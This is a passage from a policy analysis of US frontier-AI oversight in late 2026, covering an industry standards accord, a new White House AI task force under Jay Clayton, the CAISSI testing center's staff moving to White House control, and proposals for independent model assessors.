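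Under the accord, companies will write standards together, which is the part of Bessent's plan least burdensome to them. The accord does not create a regulator, make membership compulsory or give the SEC a role. Duball describes it as a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation. Trump continued to oppose such legislation, so an overseer with powers like FINRA's was unlikely that autumn. It is unclear whether officials have abandoned Bessent's plan or only put it aside.

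### The task force under Jay Clayton

On Sunday, October 4, Trump announced in a social media post that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead a new federal task force on AI. He called it the "Super Intelligence Force", while two senators called it the "White House Task Force for Super Intelligence" in a letter nine days later. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the task force will coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead in AI and protect Americans' interests. It will also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

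The Associated Press names three other members:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that the order told to widen the hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

The list, which may be incomplete, includes nobody from ONCD, the NSA, CISA, the Treasury or the Commerce Department, which together had written the framework, hosted the August meeting and tested the models.

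The story doesn't mention the task force having any power to test a model, delay a release or designate a covered frontier model. A social media post can't grant such powers, though members can use those their own agencies already have. Ferguson, for example, could investigate a company for breaking a promise. The group's influence will probably come from its access to Trump and Wiles, to whom it reports.

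As director of national intelligence, Clayton coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA. But the NSA's director reports to the Secretary of Defense, and the order doesn't list the director of national intelligence among the officials to consult about covered models. Clayton can set priorities and ask questions, but the announcement doesn't give him the power to overrule a designation.

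ONCD's position is even less clear. A task force that talks to AI companies and reports to the chief of staff could equally have become the single point of contact that companies lacked in August or another office for them to deal with. Senators Cantwell and Rounds sent their October letter to Clayton and Kratsios, not to Cairncross, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and so supervised FINRA. The announcement didn't stress this experience, but it would be useful if the administration returned to Bessent's plan.

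### From CAISI to CAISSI

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this as the start of a new era, and Trump asked Congress to put the term into law. By October 12, the press was calling the Commerce Department's testing center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order probably led to the new name, although the main evidence is the timing.

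The new name can mislead because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and the center did not switch to studying only such systems. The name also puts "innovation" ahead of "standards".

More importantly, The Information reported on October 12 that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays the story, which cites a White House official for the move and doesn't name the three. The official mentioned coordination problems. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center.

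That would have been in April, at about the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the account is right, Lutnick had already agreed to share control when Commerce was reportedly fighting in the spring to keep its lead on testing. That would help explain why Cairncross could reportedly tell the center in June to stop publishing its reviews, even though the center belonged to another department. But the claim comes from Lutnick's own department, which had a reason to describe the loss of its staff as his idea.

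On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the new arrangement was in effect, at least informally. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISSI officials had recently been "asked to informally report to an office of the White House". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), another version of the story, describes the center as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. CAISSI had published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so the halt in publishing was either new or a return to the one in June.

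The Associated Press's sources were concerned about the center's independence. It had never been fully independent, because it answered to the Commerce Secretary, a presidential appointee. But NIST has a long reputation for apolitical technical work, and companies send the center their unreleased models partly because of that reputation. The White House negotiates with the same companies, has been in a public fight with one of them and wants American AI to win. Testers who report to the White House might feel pressure to go easy on a favoured company or to find fault with another. No one has publicly described officials changing a test result.

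One argument for the move is that putting the testers under the officials who run the framework might give companies one place to ask for a review. Britain's AI Security Institute is also part of a government department, and people trust its findings largely because it publishes them. CAISSI's move to the White House would cause less concern if outsiders could still read its results.

### Has any developer used the review?

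The clearest cases of American officials testing a model before release predate the framework. By July, developers had shared Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber with the government, under testing agreements or in private negotiations. These cases show that developers will share unreleased models, but they are not evidence that any developer has followed the order's procedure.

Whether the leading models of the autumn went through it remains unconfirmed:

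| Model | Reason to expect government access | Confirmed review under the framework? | Confirmed effect on release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Testing agreement with the center | No | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | The same agreement | No | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Testing agreement; promise of June 30 to share frontier models before broad release | No | No |
| Gemini 4 (Google) | Google DeepMind's testing agreement of May | No | No |

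"No" here means only that there is no public confirmation. Given those agreements, it would be surprising if American officials had seen none of these models early. But any such access could have come entirely under the older agreements, and from outside it would look the same as a review under the framework.

The best-documented early test in the autumn was Britain's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. American officials would have needed the model by October 18 to review it for a full 30 days before OpenAI published its safety report on November 17. The British dates don't indicate whether they had it by then, had it for less time, or didn't ask for it.

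An outsider could recognise a review under the framework in a few ways. A developer could state in its safety report that the NSA had designated the model a covered frontier model, and give the dates on which officials had access. Releasing a model to selected banks and infrastructure companies weeks before everyone else might suggest a review. This would be weak evidence, though, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already staging releases for their own reasons before the order. CAISI could also publish its findings once a model was on sale, but it has reportedly stopped doing that.

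The formal procedure may have hardly worked in its first months, since companies were reportedly still unsure in September how to ask for a review. Developers with a model to release that month would have found it easier to call the officials they already knew.

### Proposals for strengthening the order

The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that works on science policy, published Mingyan Liu's proposals for improving the order on October 9. Liu names four federally funded research centers that could act as outside assessors and check the NSA's judgment:

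- the National Security Engineering Center, which the nonprofit MITRE runs;
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing;
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory;
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already work with the agencies the order put in charge of the benchmark. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, which keeps them from depending on developers' money. The government could also get a second opinion from them without making the benchmark public.

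Liu compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the program through which federal agencies approve cloud services. Under FedRAMP, independent assessors examine a service's security, and government officials then decide whether to authorise it. The comparison fits the division of labour, but fits less well on openness, because FedRAMP's security requirements are public and cloud companies know in advance what the assessors will look for.

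The research centers are also more independent of the developers than of the NSA. They depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing. A center that relies on the NSA for its budget might hesitate to tell the NSA's director that a threshold is wrong. Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute would therefore be a better choice, and the government could ask two centers to assess the same model separately.

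Liu's other proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. This would be cheaper and quicker because it requires no new testing and no disclosure of information about any model. It would also address one of the easiest ways to abuse the process, giving early access to friends. But the White House has been tightening its control over the program, and officials could ignore NIST's criteria unless the framework made them binding.

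Neither proposal addresses the problem that the summer's breaches exposed, because both concern models that a developer has chosen to submit. The accord goes further on that problem, at least as written. But the administration could carry out Liu's proposals under the existing order, without waiting for Congress.

### The position in early December

A developer with a new frontier model in early December 2026 had more offices to consider than in August. Under the order, the NSA still decided whether a model was covered. The developer's usual contacts at CAISSI might now report to Kratsios or Cairncross, and Clayton's task force was assigned to coordinate policy but had no stated role in reviews. If the developer had signed the accord, it also had to find an outside auditor, although there was no agreed standard for the auditor to apply.

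Moving the testers might eventually reduce the confusion if it puts the same two officials in charge of both the technical work and the dealings with companies. For now, a company that did not attend the August 4 meeting can read what the six signatories promised to do, but not what the government will do with a model the company hands over.
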